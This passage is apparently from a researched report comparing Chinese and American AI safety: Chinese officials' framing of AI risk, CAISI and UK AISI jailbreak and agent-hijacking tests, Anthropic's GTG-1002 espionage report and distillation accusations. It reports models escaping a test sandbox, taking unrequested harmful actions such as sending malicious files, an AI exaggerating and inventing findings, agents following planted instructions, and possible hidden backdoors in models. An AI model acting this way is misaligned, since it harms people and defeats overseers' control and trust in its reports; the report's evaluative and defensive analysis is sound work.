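Chen names the two American models as signs of a leap in hacking ability, but he does not allege that anyone has used either model against China, as Martin (2026) points out in *China spy chief points at US AI models in cyber threat warning*. Some summaries suggest a broader accusation. He names the models under his second risk, while the phrase "hostile forces" belongs to his first, propaganda, as the Chinese wording in HK01's *國安部長撰文列舉AI「6大風險」 包括影響政治安全及大規模洩密* makes clear. Under the second risk he also says that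 "some countries and organizations" can now carry out complex attacks quickly and cheaply, and readers can easily connect these with the hostile forces in the previous paragraph.

Chen reasons from what a rival could do and cites no case in which it did so. OpenAI did the same in 2025 when it warned that the CCP could force DeepSeek to alter its models. The technical part of Chen's warning is still sound, and the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance that includes the United States, had made a similar prediction about AI and hacking in June. Martin adds that Chen left out China's own offensive hacking, which Beijing routinely denies.

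Chen's complaints about hacking and about closed models are also hard to reconcile. His praise of AI as an "international public good" seems to favor publishing the weights of Mythos Preview, but if Anthropic had done that, every group he fears could have had a copy. The two complaints are consistent only if his real objection is that Americans decide who gets access. His remedy is for China to control its own core technologies, including advanced chips.

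### What *anquan* covers

Chen could put rumors, hacking and leaked data on one list because Chinese uses a single word, *anquan*, for both safety and security. The official English version of a policy statement, the Cyberspace Administration of China's *Global AI Governance Initiative* (2023), calls on governments to put "equal emphasis on development and security". The Chinese text, the Cyberspace Administration of China's *全球人工智能治理倡议* (2023), uses *anquan* for "security". It also lists *anquan* with reliability and controllability among the qualities AI should have, where an English speaker might well say "safety". So a Chinese official who promises AI *anquan* may mean that a model won't escape its operators, that it won't help a terrorist, or that it won't criticize the Communist Party.

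The Chinese regulator's rules for public chatbots list political risks first. The Cyberspace Administration released the standards in March 2025, and they took effect that November. According to the China Media Project, a research group that studies Chinese media and political language, developers must filter training data and guard against 31 main risks. The list begins with violations of "core socialist values", which include undermining national unity and endangering national security. Developers must also keep a bank of at least 2,000 test questions, covering every language and type of content that the service offers, and update it at least monthly.

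A set of sample questions, partly written by a body that helped draft the standard, gives an idea of what counts as a safe answer. For instance, a safe answer treats advocating human rights as a possible threat to state power. When the China Media Project asked three Chinese models in English to recommend exchange programs for preserving Uyghur culture, the DeepSeek and Zhipu models gave only statements about how hard the government works to protect ethnic cultures. Alibaba's model recommended some programs, along with government initiatives.

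Some of the 31 risks match international standards, and part of the process protects ordinary users. But a model can pass this review because it is politically reliable, so when a Chinese company states that its model meets national safety standards, a foreign reader still doesn't know how the model would handle a question about nerve gas. Pledges are ambiguous in the same way. In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Zhipu, signed a commitment on AI *anquan* that some Western researchers took as agreement on catastrophic risks. Ten of the 17 also contributed to the standard. Anthropic's Jack Clark told Congress in June 2025 that the risks of misbehaving AI can't be managed in China, but he also wrote on his blog that "China cares about the same safety risks as us", a line the China Media Project quotes with some skepticism.

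### Loss of control and misuse

Still, *anquan* also covers the dangers that worry Amodei, and Chinese leaders mentioned them repeatedly in 2026. Early that year, Xi told the Politburo, one of the party's highest bodies, that China needed monitoring, warning and emergency response systems to prepare for risks that included technology getting out of control. China Cyberspace's *智启新潮护安澜* (2026), a review of the country's cybersecurity work, quotes this alongside his 17 July speech at the World AI Conference. In that speech, he asked how humans should live with machines that begin to think, and how to guarantee safety when algorithms take part in decisions. People's Daily's *以系统思维筑牢智能时代网络安全人民防线* (2026) repeated the questions in November.

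Officials and scientists can cite a phrase in a list or a few rhetorical questions when they propose something more specific, but such language doesn't commit anyone to anything. The regulator released its governance framework on 14 September, the day after Chen's article appeared. The framework identifies "loss of control" as a core risk and concentrates on autonomous agents and robots. Martin notes that it is guidance without legal force.

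*How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) reports that a small group of Chinese scientists already had this concern in the late 2010s, and that leading Chinese AI figures later joined international statements, including one on the risk of human extinction. In February 2025 this circle launched the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), which calls itself China's counterpart to bodies such as UK AISI. Its experts include Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister, and Andrew Yao, China's only winner of the Turing Award, computing's highest prize.

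CnAISDA is a network of universities and research institutes centered on Tsinghua University. When Singer and colleagues studied it in mid-2025, its main job was to represent China abroad. It did not test frontier models at the time, but several of its members did. Those members tested for content that embarrasses China and for help with making dangerous chemicals, among other things. The government supported CnAISDA, but the exact relationship between the two was unclear. Singer and colleagues think the experts are sincere and the government backed them mostly because it wanted a voice in international discussions.

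Misuse gets attention too. In March 2026, Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy published *非国家行为体滥用人工智能及其对国际安全的影响* (Lu, Xiao and colleagues, 2026), a report on how terrorists and criminal gangs could abuse frontier AI. It followed talks in Munich with the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, and a conflict-mediation organization. The chapter on the risks and on disagreements about them is by Xiao Qian, the Tsinghua scholar who told the *Global Times* six months later that Amodei was protecting his company. She evidently takes the danger seriously even though she distrusts Amodei, who also warns about it.

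### Does China neglect AI risk?

The record contradicts the charge of "neglect" if it means that Chinese leaders ignore the possibility of losing control of AI, but the charge is much stronger if it means that China has done little to make its developers guard against it. The review that a chatbot must pass before launch puts political content first, the framework on loss of control is voluntary, and CnAISDA has no power over companies. *China's spy chief warns 'hostile forces' using AI to threaten national security*, in The New Indian Express, notes that Chen's article, one of Beijing's most detailed on AI risk, does not mention existential risk or slowing down. By this measure, Washington is open to a similar charge. The Trump administration rejected AI regulation in the same weeks, arguing that China was not slowing down, and CAISI tests only what American companies choose to submit.

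Schaefer thinks China does take AI risk seriously but won't accept that its own progress is the problem, and this reading explains more of the evidence. *China Cyberspace* illustrates the dangers of AI with the attack on Hugging Face by an OpenAI model and OpenAI's decision in August to slow work on its next model, Astra, for safety reasons. Both examples are American, and in the first a Chinese open model helps Hugging Face. The magazine accepts that a model can get out of control, and its examples come partly from OpenAI's own disclosures.

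The official position makes more sense as an objection to being singled out than as a claim that Chinese AI is harmless. A model's tendency to deceive its developers doesn't depend on their nationality, but Chinese companies also build autonomous agents, and the regulator's own framework treats loss of control over agents as a core risk. Speeches are weak evidence for Schaefer's reading, because a government can acknowledge a risk without acting on it. A better test would be whether Beijing ever holds back a strong Chinese model because it is dangerous. Schaefer thinks a major security incident could turn the government against releasing open weights. She also expects, based on its handling of COVID-19, that it would withhold information about what had happened. Outsiders might then see Chinese companies stop publishing models and never learn why.

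### Silence and agreement under censorship

In his post, Liu stopped describing the communist future because he worried that the description wouldn't get past the censors. He was praising communism, so the rules are evidently hard to predict even for someone who supports the official ideology. People who can't predict the rules leave things out, and readers can't tell what is missing.

Censorship weakens some inferences more than others. A Chinese researcher who agrees with Amodei that the Communist Party would use AI for repression can't safely publish that opinion, so it's almost impossible to tell from Chinese forums how many people hold it. DeepSeek's silence about Liu could mean agreement, indifference or caution. Liu's post stayed online, which suggests that officials could tolerate it, but not that they approved of it. Chen's silence on existential risk is more informative, because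 a minister has far more freedom to choose his subjects than an engineer does. But his ministry's job is to watch for foreign enemies, and the science ministry might list different risks.

Anyone can check an argument, regardless of what the speaker was free to say. Xiang's point that Amodei asks for cooperation and containment at once is no weaker for appearing in a state newspaper. But a statement is better evidence of sincere belief when it could get the speaker into trouble. An engineer who attacks Anthropic runs little risk in China. Chen Deli probably took a greater risk when he warned about AI's effects on society, a topic that Thorbecke says Beijing has spent years trying to bury.

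## Are Chinese models less safe than American ones when tested?

When the same testers have evaluated both, leading Chinese models have usually complied with more harmful requests than leading American ones. The gap was very large for DeepSeek's 2025 models and smaller for some newer Chinese models. But few of these comparisons tested similar models under the same conditions. CAISI, for example, ran Z.ai's open-weight GLM-5.2 without added filters and compared it with closed American models that had their developers' filters in place. In two tests that included a wider range of American models, some of them did about as badly as the Chinese ones.

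### CAISI's evaluation of DeepSeek

On 30 September 2025, CAISI published a comparison of three DeepSeek models (R1, R1-0528 and V3.1) with OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss and Anthropic's Opus 4. Of the American models, only gpt-oss has open weights. CAISI ran 19 benchmarks, some public and some private, according to *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, the announcement by its parent agency, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). The best American model beat V3.1, the best DeepSeek model, on almost all of the 13 benchmarks that measured performance, and it solved over 20% more of the software engineering and hacking tasks. Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek* (2025) reported that GPT-5-mini matched V3.1 at 35% lower cost.

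CAISI's DeepSeek evaluation also covered security and censorship. To measure agent hijacking, testers give an AI agent an ordinary job, such as summarizing emails, plant an attacker's instructions in the data it has to read, and check whether it follows them. CAISI's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* explains the method. Hijacked DeepSeek agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and gave away login credentials, all in a simulated environment. CAISI found that R1-0528, the most secure of the three DeepSeek models, was on average 12 times more likely than the American frontier models to follow the malicious instructions.

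CAISI applied a common jailbreaking technique to plainly malicious requests. DeepSeek's R1-0528 responded to 94% of them, compared with 8% for the American reference models. On politically sensitive questions, the DeepSeek models echoed four times as many inaccurate and misleading Communist Party narratives as the American ones.

NIST's announcement leaves out the rates behind the hijacking and censorship ratios, but *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* (Ticong, 2025) reports some of those rates.

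| What CAISI measured | DeepSeek model | DeepSeek's rate | American rate | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hijacked agent tried to send out two-factor login codes | R1 | 37% | 4% | About 9 |
| Responded to malicious requests under a jailbreak | R1-0528 | 94% | 8% | About 12 |
| Matched misleading party narratives, in English | V3.1 | 5% | 2–3% | About 2 |
| Matched misleading party narratives, in Chinese | V3.1 | 12% | 2–3% | 4 to 6 |

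The jailbreak gap is large however one expresses it. A model that responds to 94 of 100 malicious requests has almost no working defense against that technique. The 12-fold hijacking figure is harder to interpret without the failure rates, because it depends heavily on how rarely the American models failed. Suppose testers attack two models 200 times each. If one fails once and the other 12 times, the second is 12 times more likely to fail, although it resisted 94% of the attacks. One more failure by the better model would cut that ratio to 6. If the models instead fail 16 and 192 times, the ratio is again 12, but the second model fails almost every time.

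The gap for the two-factor codes is 33 percentage points, so the high ratio isn't just the result of a small denominator. But the ratio assumes that the attacker gets only one try. With 25 independent attempts, a 4% chance of success per attempt becomes a 64% chance of at least one success, and a 37% chance becomes nearly 100%, so the ratio drops from nine to less than two. Real attempts aren't independent, so this calculation exaggerates the effect. When CAISI repeated five hijacking attacks 25 times each against Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from October 2024, the average success rate rose from 57% to 80%. In the same experiments, CAISI and UK AISI designed new attacks specifically for Claude, and the success rate on one set of tasks rose from 11% to 81%, so an American model that had done well against known attacks was easy to hijack with some effort.

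Of the three ratios, the one for censorship reflects the smallest absolute difference. In English, V3.1 and the American models differed by two or three answers in a hundred.

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said in the announcement that the evaluation showed why "relying on foreign AI is dangerous and shortsighted". However, CAISI had tested models from only one foreign company, DeepSeek. The results support avoiding the tested models for some jobs, particularly as agents that read untrusted email, but they provide no evidence about French models and little about those from Alibaba, another Chinese company.

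### The first tests of R1

Security companies had reached similar conclusions within two weeks of R1's release in January 2025. Researchers from Cisco and the University of Pennsylvania tried 50 common jailbreak prompts on R1, and all 50 worked, Fortune (2025) reported. They ran the same kind of test on five American models, including Meta's open-weight Llama 3.1 405B, and R1 was the only model to fail every time, according to SecurityWeek. With only 50 prompts, the true jailbreak success rate could still be as low as about 94%. The startup Enkrypt AI claimed that R1 was 11 times more likely to generate harmful content. The Cloud Security Alliance put that ratio in a headline, but it has the same problem as CAISI's ratio.

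Cisco and Enkrypt sell security products for AI, so they benefit commercially from alarming results. Anthropic, which reported in the same period that R1 answered most of its questions about biological weapons, competes with DeepSeek. These interests are a reason to look for confirmation, and CAISI, which sells no products, later provided some. But R1 is now an old model, so these tests are not good evidence about current Chinese models.

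### Training, filters and servers

Axios' *DeepSeek's models are easier to manipulate than U.S. counterparts, research finds* (2025) reported the jailbreaks alongside the security company Wiz's discovery that a DeepSeek database containing users' chat histories and secret keys was open to the internet. The exposed database was a failure of DeepSeek's servers and had nothing to do with how easy R1 was to jailbreak.

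CAISI uses "model-level safeguards" for the training that makes a model refuse harmful requests and "system-level safeguards" for the filters that a hosting company adds. Someone who downloads the weights gets the model without the filters and can retrain it to comply with harmful requests. Developers can also retrain a model to be safer, as Huawei and Zhejiang University did to make DeepSeek-R1-Safe. Ticong reports that Huawei says this version blocks nearly all common threats.

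A jailbreak rate for an open-weight model is only a minimum estimate of how easily the model can be misused. It measures misuse through prompts, but a person with some technical skill can also weaken the safeguards by modifying the weights. This is as true of gpt-oss and Llama as it is of R1.

Censorship also comes from training, since it persists when testers run the weights themselves, and it varies by language. CAISI tested Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking in late 2025 and found that it agreed with about 26% of party talking points in Chinese, 7% in English, and very few in Spanish or Arabic. CAISI had enlarged its set of questions by then, so these figures aren't comparable with those for DeepSeek in the table. The Central European Institute of Asian Studies (CEIAS) asked Chinese models about politics and human rights in other countries. On sensitive topics, Kimi switched to party messaging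 in about a third of its answers and DeepSeek in about a quarter, sometimes no longer discussing the country in question at all. These results are a good reason not to use the models for political research, but they aren't evidence about whether the models would help someone make a nerve agent.

### Newer Chinese models

CAISI's later results on safeguards are less one-sided. Its *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) came out in July, a month after Z.ai released the model. It found that GLM-5.2 refused most of 30 hacking requests with an openly malicious purpose, even with the most effective of 30 public jailbreaks. The jailbreaks often made its answers less detailed. None of 31 publicly available hijacking attacks worked on it. CAISI also used an automated system to develop attacks tailored to each model, testing them on a single attacker task. GLM-5.2 resisted these attacks longer than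 the other open-weight models but not as long as the closed American ones.

GLM-5.2 did worse when requests didn't state a harmful intent. It never refused any of ten tasks that involved turning known software flaws into working attacks. It also answered sensitive biology questions more often and in more detail than the American models, though less often than other Chinese ones. Whether its failure to refuse the hacking tasks is a defect depends on who is asking, since the same permissiveness made it useful to Hugging Face when the company was defending itself against OpenAI's agents.

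CAISI acknowledges that its comparison with American models was uneven. It tested the OpenAI and Anthropic models through cloud services with the developers' filters on, as the public gets them. It downloaded the Chinese weights and ran them without added filters, as they would run if a customer hosted them. CAISI did not use Z.ai's own service and warns that results there might differ. This setup fairly tests what a user of each product encounters, but it can't show whether Z.ai or Anthropic trained its model better, because Anthropic's filters may have contributed to its results.

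FAR.AI, a research organization, avoided part of this problem by testing DeepSeek V4 Pro through DeepSeek's official service. *Security Stress Test* (Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine, 2026) reports that the model blocked every harmful request made directly. But three kinds of jailbreak, none of which required much skill, got past any filters on the service 98 to 100% of the time in every area tested, including chemical and biological weapons. One had circulated on social media for an earlier DeepSeek model and worked unchanged. The jailbroken model kept nearly all of its ability. The researchers did not try the same attacks on an American model, so their results are strong evidence that DeepSeek's safeguards are weak but no evidence about the size of the gap between Chinese and American models. CAISI (2026) evaluated V4 Pro only for capability and cost. It found the model cheaper than GPT-5.4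 mini on five of seven benchmarks, the reverse of its cost finding about V3.1, which makes it harder to believe that CAISI simply reports whatever flatters American companies.

In July 2026 the British and American institutes jointly tested Kimi K3. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that the model's safeguards did not stop it from attempting to develop exploits, programs that take advantage of software flaws, or from attacking a simulated network. But the institutes had the American models' filters switched off for this evaluation, because they wanted to measure the most each model could do. The results are therefore a fair comparison of hacking ability but not of safeguards. They show that Kimi K3's safeguards were inadequate, but include no equivalent result for the American models.

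### American models as a control

If Chinese models do worse mainly because their developers publish the weights, then American open-weight models should also do badly. CAISI's DeepSeek evaluation included one, gpt-oss, but NIST's announcement combines its results with those of the other American models. Two other tests come closer to controlling for open weights.

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) analyzes a public contest in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts to hijack agents running on 13 models. The organizers hid the models' names from the contestants. An attack generally counted only if the agent carried out the harmful action and its final answer gave the user no sign of it. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro did worst, with 8.5% of attempts succeeding, compared with 4.8% for Moonshot's Kimi K2 and 0.5% for Anthropic's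 Claude Opus 4.5. Gemini was therefore 17 times as vulnerable as Claude, although both are closed American models. That ratio is larger than the 12-fold gap between DeepSeek and the American models in 2025, but the difference between Gemini and Claude was only eight percentage points.

The researchers then replayed 2,679 successful attacks against every model. Since each of these had already worked at least once, the rates were much higher:

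| Model | Developer | Attacks that worked when replayed |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 VL 235B | Alibaba (China) | 53% |
| Nova 1 Premier | Amazon (US) | 51% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Google (US) | 45% |
| Kimi K2, with reasoning on | Moonshot (China) | 30% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Google (US) | 16% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Anthropic (US) | 2.5% |

Open-weight models, including Meta's SecAlign-70B as well as the Chinese ones, were generally less robust. The researchers conclude that robustness depends more on a model's family and training than on how capable it is. Several of them work for Anthropic, OpenAI or Meta, and Anthropic's and OpenAI's models did well, but hundreds of outsiders made the attacks. A more serious limitation is that contestants chose where to spend their effort. CAISI, which helped with the analysis, notes in *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* that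 contestants broke every model at least once.

The other test, *AI Safety Study for DeepSeek V4, Kimi K2.6, and Nemotron 3 Ultra* (Yucesoy and Erdogan, 2026), compared Nvidia's open-weight Nemotron 3 Ultra with Claude Opus 4.8 and two Chinese open-weight models, DeepSeek V4 and Kimi K2.6. On well-known public benchmarks, Nemotron and Kimi scored within 1.4 points of Claude on a 100-point scale, while DeepSeek was 16 points behind. In a second round, an AI attacker adapted its approach to each model and inspected the model's written-out reasoning. It got a confirmed failure in 10% of attempts on Claude, 42% on Kimi, 49% on Nemotron and 63% on DeepSeek.

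With about 60 attempts per model, the differences between Nemotron and the two Chinese models could be chance, but Claude's advantage is too large for that. However, a cloud company, Ubicloud, commissioned the study, and Claude Opus 4.8, which performed best, helped run the tests and write the results. The attacker was GLM-5.2, and a different attacker might have found different weaknesses. Yucesoy and Erdogan suspect that the protections around Anthropic's service explain most of the gap, but they call this an interpretation because they didn't test Claude without those protections.

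These studies differ in what they can support:

| Test | Chinese models | American closed models | American open-weight model |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI on GLM-5.2's safeguards | Downloaded weights, no added filters | Cloud services, filters on | None |
| UK AISI and CAISI on Kimi K3 | Safeguards on | Filters off | None in the main comparisons |
| Struppek and colleagues | DeepSeek's own service | None | None |
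| Dziemian and colleagues | DeepSeek V3.1, Kimi K2, Qwen3 VL | Models from five companies | SecAlign-70B |
| Yucesoy and Erdogan | Developers' own services | Claude, through Anthropic's service | Nemotron 3 Ultra |

The best-protected models in these tests come from two American companies, Anthropic and OpenAI. DeepSeek's models have been weak in every test and over several generations, so releasing the weights can't alone account for its record. Apart from these cases, whether a model is Chinese predicts little about how well it does. Kimi K2.6 did about as well as Nemotron, and Kimi K2 did better than Gemini 2.5 Pro. A properly controlled test would run several American and Chinese open-weight models of the same age on the same machines without filters.

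### Why capability matters

Weak safeguards add less danger when the model is less capable, because a detailed answer to a question about weapons does little harm if it is wrong. CAISI's biology test of GLM-5.2 measured whether the model answered and in how much detail, but not whether its answers were correct.

Testers have measured hacking ability directly. In July 2026, UK AISI estimated in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro performed about as well as the best closed models from four to seven months earlier. Open-weight models had trailed by six to ten months through most of 2025. CAISI similarly found that GLM-5.2, released in June, was about as good at hacking as Anthropic's Opus 4.6, released in February. The gap seems to be larger outside narrow hacking tasks. Clark (2026) quotes UK AISI to that effect in *Import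 AI 465*, and CAISI put V4 Pro about eight months behind on a mix of subjects that included science and mathematics.

A lag of a few months means abilities an American company sells behind filters in February may be available to anyone, without filters, by summer. Until then, defenders can use the better model to find and fix flaws. UK AISI warned that this leaves them only a "short window", and the window has been shrinking.

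The Kimi K3 assessment can be used to roughly compare how useful Kimi K3 and closed models would be to a criminal. The institutes had each model attempt a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. Kimi K3 succeeded in one of ten attempts. In earlier tests, the two best publicly released closed models succeeded in six and seven of ten. Suppose a hacker could use either Kimi K3 or the better closed model, which is American. If the American model's filters stopped six of every seven attempts, it would also succeed one time in ten overall. If they stopped a larger share, Kimi K3 would be more dangerous despite being weaker, because it has no effective safeguards. If they stopped a smaller share, the American model would be more dangerous. The institutes had switched the filters off, so we can't tell from their results which model is more dangerous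 in practice. Because Kimi K3 made only ten attempts, its true success rate could also be anywhere from below 1% to about 45%. The test also didn't include anyone defending the network.

A hacker who can't get past a closed model's filters will turn to the best open-weight model, so the danger a new release adds depends on what people could already download. On average, Kimi K3 reached step 17 of the simulated attack, while GLM-5.2, the strongest open-weight model at hacking a month earlier, reached step 11. TechInformed reported that Moonshot later released Kimi K3's weights under a custom license, so anyone with the hardware can now use the more capable model. The best open-weight model at hacking was not always Chinese. In CAISI's 2025 results, OpenAI's gpt-oss solved 49.5% of the tasks on one hacking benchmark, compared with 40% each for Kimi K2 Thinking and DeepSeek V3.1, though Kimi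 K2 Thinking beat gpt-oss on another.

More capable models can also be less safe in a way that jailbreak tests miss, by doing things nobody asked for. In 122 test runs with seven models, UK AISI counted 19 actions outside the scope of the test, including sending malicious files to real people. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, according to Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*. UK AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and turned off the developers' filters. The Chinese model Kimi K3 has overstepped too, escaping a British test environment by exploiting a configuration error, according to OECD's *Chinese AI Model Kimi K3 Escapes UK Cybersecurity Sandbox* (2026), an AI-generated entry in an incident database. These incidents are too few, and their conditions too different, to rank the two countries, but they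 show that a model can be excellent at refusing harmful requests and still cause harm.

### What the tests can't show about Beijing

The tests give little evidence that weak safeguards are part of a threat from the Chinese government, though American officials often present them that way. A model that anyone can jailbreak will help people who want to attack China as readily as people who want to attack the United States, so Beijing seems unlikely to want weak safeguards. Simpler explanations fit the results better. DeepSeek may have used its limited computing power to make its models more capable, or it may care less than Anthropic does about jailbreaks. The Chinese rules for chatbots also put political content first. Any of these could produce a model that refuses direct requests but complies when someone uses a recycled jailbreak, and jailbreak rates don't show which explanation is right.

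Censorship is the only result clearly linked to the state, because the regulator requires it. The pattern looks more like domestic censorship carrying over into use abroad than an effort to influence foreigners. If influence were the aim, the slant would probably be strongest in foreign languages and on countries that matter to Beijing. Instead, CAISI found Kimi K2 Thinking most slanted in Chinese and hardly slanted in Spanish or Arabic, and CEIAS found that the topic triggered the party line regardless of a country's relations with China. Whatever the intent, foreign users who get Beijing's position in place of an answer are misinformed.

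These tests also do not show whether OpenAI was right to warn in 2025 that the Chinese government could force DeepSeek to build harmful behavior into its models. A model with a hidden instruction to write insecure code for certain users could still refuse every jailbreak and resist every hijacking attempt. To look for such an instruction, testers would have to give a model the same task many times, vary who appears to be asking, and check whether the quality of its work changes. A consistent difference would be evidence of tampering, although testers would still have to find out who was responsible. Finding no difference would be some evidence against tampering, but it could not rule out a trigger the testers hadn't tried.

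## How strong is the evidence for the espionage and copying accusations?

There is good public evidence that Chinese companies have trained models on the outputs of American ones, but much less evidence that the Chinese government organized it. The best-known accusation of AI espionage is harder to judge because most of the evidence for it is in Anthropic's private logs.

### The GTG-1002 report

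In November 2025, Anthropic accused a Chinese state-sponsored group, which it labeled GTG-1002, of using Claude to break into computer networks with little human help. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) says the company detected the operation in mid-September and, over the next ten days, banned accounts, warned the targets and worked with the authorities. CyberScoop's *China's 'autonomous' AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work* overstated the damage Anthropic had claimed, reporting at least 30 breached organizations when Anthropic had described about 30 targets and only "a handful" of successful intrusions.

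| What Anthropic asserted | What the report showed | What outsiders could check |
|---|---|---|
| A Chinese state-sponsored group was responsible | No grounds | Nothing |
| The group targeted about 30 organizations and got into a handful | The types of organization, such as government agencies and chemical manufacturers, but no names | Only the targets and the authorities could confirm it |
| Claude did 80 to 90% of the tactical work | A description of each stage, with examples of how long Claude and the humans spent | Whether the examples fit the percentage, but not the logs behind them |

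Investigators usually attribute a hacking operation by checking whether the hackers' servers, tools, targets and working hours match those in a known group's earlier operations. One match is weak evidence, because different groups rent the same servers, download the same public tools and sometimes deliberately imitate each other. Several independent matches are much stronger evidence. To connect the group to a government, investigators need further evidence, such as an intercepted message, a payment or a set of targets that only a government would care about.

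Security companies normally publish indicators of compromise with such a report. These are traces an intruder leaves behind, such as a domain name, an internet address or the digital fingerprint of a malicious file. Other organizations can search their own records for these traces. Researchers can also use them to test the attribution. For example, a company might recognize one of the servers from an earlier Chinese or Russian operation.

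Anthropic claimed "high confidence" that the group was Chinese and state-sponsored, but it published no indicators of compromise. Kevin Beaumont, a British security researcher, wrote that "there's nothing in the report" defenders could act on. A specialist known as djnn, quoted by The Stack, complained that outsiders could verify very little of the report. File fingerprints might not have helped much, since the group mostly used public tools, but server addresses would have.

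Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's threat intelligence team, answered some of this in CyberScoop. He said the company had shared indicators privately with technology firms and research labs. He said it named China because the group's servers and behavior overlapped with those of earlier Chinese state-sponsored hackers, and its targets suited the goals of the Ministry of State Security. The hackers also mostly worked from nine to six, took weekends off and appeared to stop for a Chinese holiday. Klein said he had other evidence that he couldn't disclose.

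These are normal grounds for attribution. The most important is the overlap with earlier operations, which is also the one outsiders most need the indicators to check. The working hours add little, because Beijing is in the same time zone as Taipei and Singapore.

Tiffany Saade, an AI researcher at Cisco, asked why Chinese state hackers would use a closely monitored American model when they could build their own, and suggested that they wanted Washington to notice. A simpler explanation is that Claude was good at the work and the hackers accepted the risk of losing some accounts. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, accused Anthropic of seeking regulatory capture, but his accusation is not evidence about who the hackers were.

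The doubts about autonomy are better founded. In two examples worked through by Anthropic, Claude was active for one to six hours and a person for two to 20 minutes, so Claude accounted for 86 to 99% of the time. But time spent is a poor measure of who did the difficult part. Klein said that the hardest task was building the software that directed Claude, and that people did it. Anthropic sees only what passes through Claude, so it could not have measured that work directly. CyberScoop also counted at least four points where a person checked Claude's output. Anthropic admits that Claude exaggerated its findings and sometimes made them up.

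Klein estimated that the operation would otherwise have needed about ten people. A tool that lets a few hackers do the work of ten is alarming, but that is less than Anthropic implied with the phrase "largely executed without human intervention". Jen Easterly, a former head of the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, credited Anthropic for disclosing the attacks but pointed out that outsiders still didn't know which tasks AI had sped up.

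Other companies had reported similar activity. In October 2025 the security company Volexity published a report with indicators on a group it believed was linked to China and using language models. OpenAI described comparable misuse of its own models that month. Both reports make Anthropic's account more plausible, but they predate it and don't test its attribution.

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) calls the 2025 operation a "suspected state-sponsored campaign". This is more cautious than the original report, though the wording may just be looser. Anthropic also warns that sophistication is no longer a reliable sign of who is behind an operation, since individuals with AI can now do what once took a state. This removes one common reason for suspecting a government, including in the case of GTG-1002. The same report gives more detail on a Russian espionage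 group. Anthropic names the group's malware, includes a section for indicators of compromise and connects its attribution to earlier public reporting, so the company can evidently publish such details when it chooses to.

The intrusions are the most believable part of the GTG-1002 report, because Anthropic was admitting that its safeguards had failed and had told targets and authorities who could have contradicted it. The Chinese government's role is plausible, but anyone who hasn't seen the private indicators has to rely largely on Anthropic's word.

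### The distillation accusations

Anthropic explained more of its reasoning in February 2026, when it accused three Chinese companies of distilling Claude. Its *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) attributes over 13 million of the 16 million exchanges to MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot and only about 150,000 to DeepSeek. Anthropic said it had matched internet addresses and request data, traced the DeepSeek accounts to particular researchers, and matched the Moonshot traffic to the public profiles of senior staff. It also said that other companies had seen the same actors on their platforms, and that MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to a new Anthropic model within 24 hours of its release.

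If these descriptions are accurate, the attribution is strong. Anthropic wrote that it was publishing "to make the evidence available to everyone", but it published only an account of the evidence, not the records.

The US government made its own accusation on 22 July, when Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology director, wrote that "we have information" that Moonshot had distilled Anthropic's Fable 5 to develop Kimi K3. He did not say what the information was, but he described an internal platform that switched between routes of access to avoid detection, according to SiliconANGLE's *Senior White House official accuses Moonshot AI* (2026). Semafor's *US says China’s Moonshot stole from Anthropic* (2026) reported that the White House also alleged improper use of Nvidia chips. The Chinese embassy called the claims "entirely unfounded".

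The three American agencies' advisory of 8 September was much more detailed. It named DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, Z.ai and another startup, StepFun. It also listed the American models that each company used and the abilities it wanted, according to SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026). CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of ‘systematic’ distillation of U.S. AI models* counts 18 American models that Moonshot alone allegedly distilled. Chen and Li (2026) objected in the *Global Times* article *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* that the advisory "provided no evidence".

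This objection is partly right. Specific accusations are easier to rebut than vague ones, and The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* reports that none of the six companies responded to requests for comment. But the detail doesn't prove the accusations, and some of it matches what Anthropic had published in February, including MiniMax's switch within 24 hours. The agencies also cite industry disclosures about networks of fraudulent accounts. They may have intelligence of their own, but on these points the advisory and Anthropic's post don't count as two independent sources.

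| Claim | What the accusers published | What outsiders could check | What has come out since February |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese labs used fraudulent accounts | Totals and types of evidence | Whether a market in such access exists | Independent research has documented the market |
| The outputs went into particular models | Lists of American and Chinese models | Release dates and Chinese research papers | Papers confirm the practice, mostly for smaller models |
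| The Chinese government probably knew | One hedged phrase | Chinese policy documents | Beijing encourages distillation in general |
| This is theft | The companies' terms of use | The terms and the law | US officials call it theft; Chinese officials dispute this |

### Accounts, exchanges and tokens

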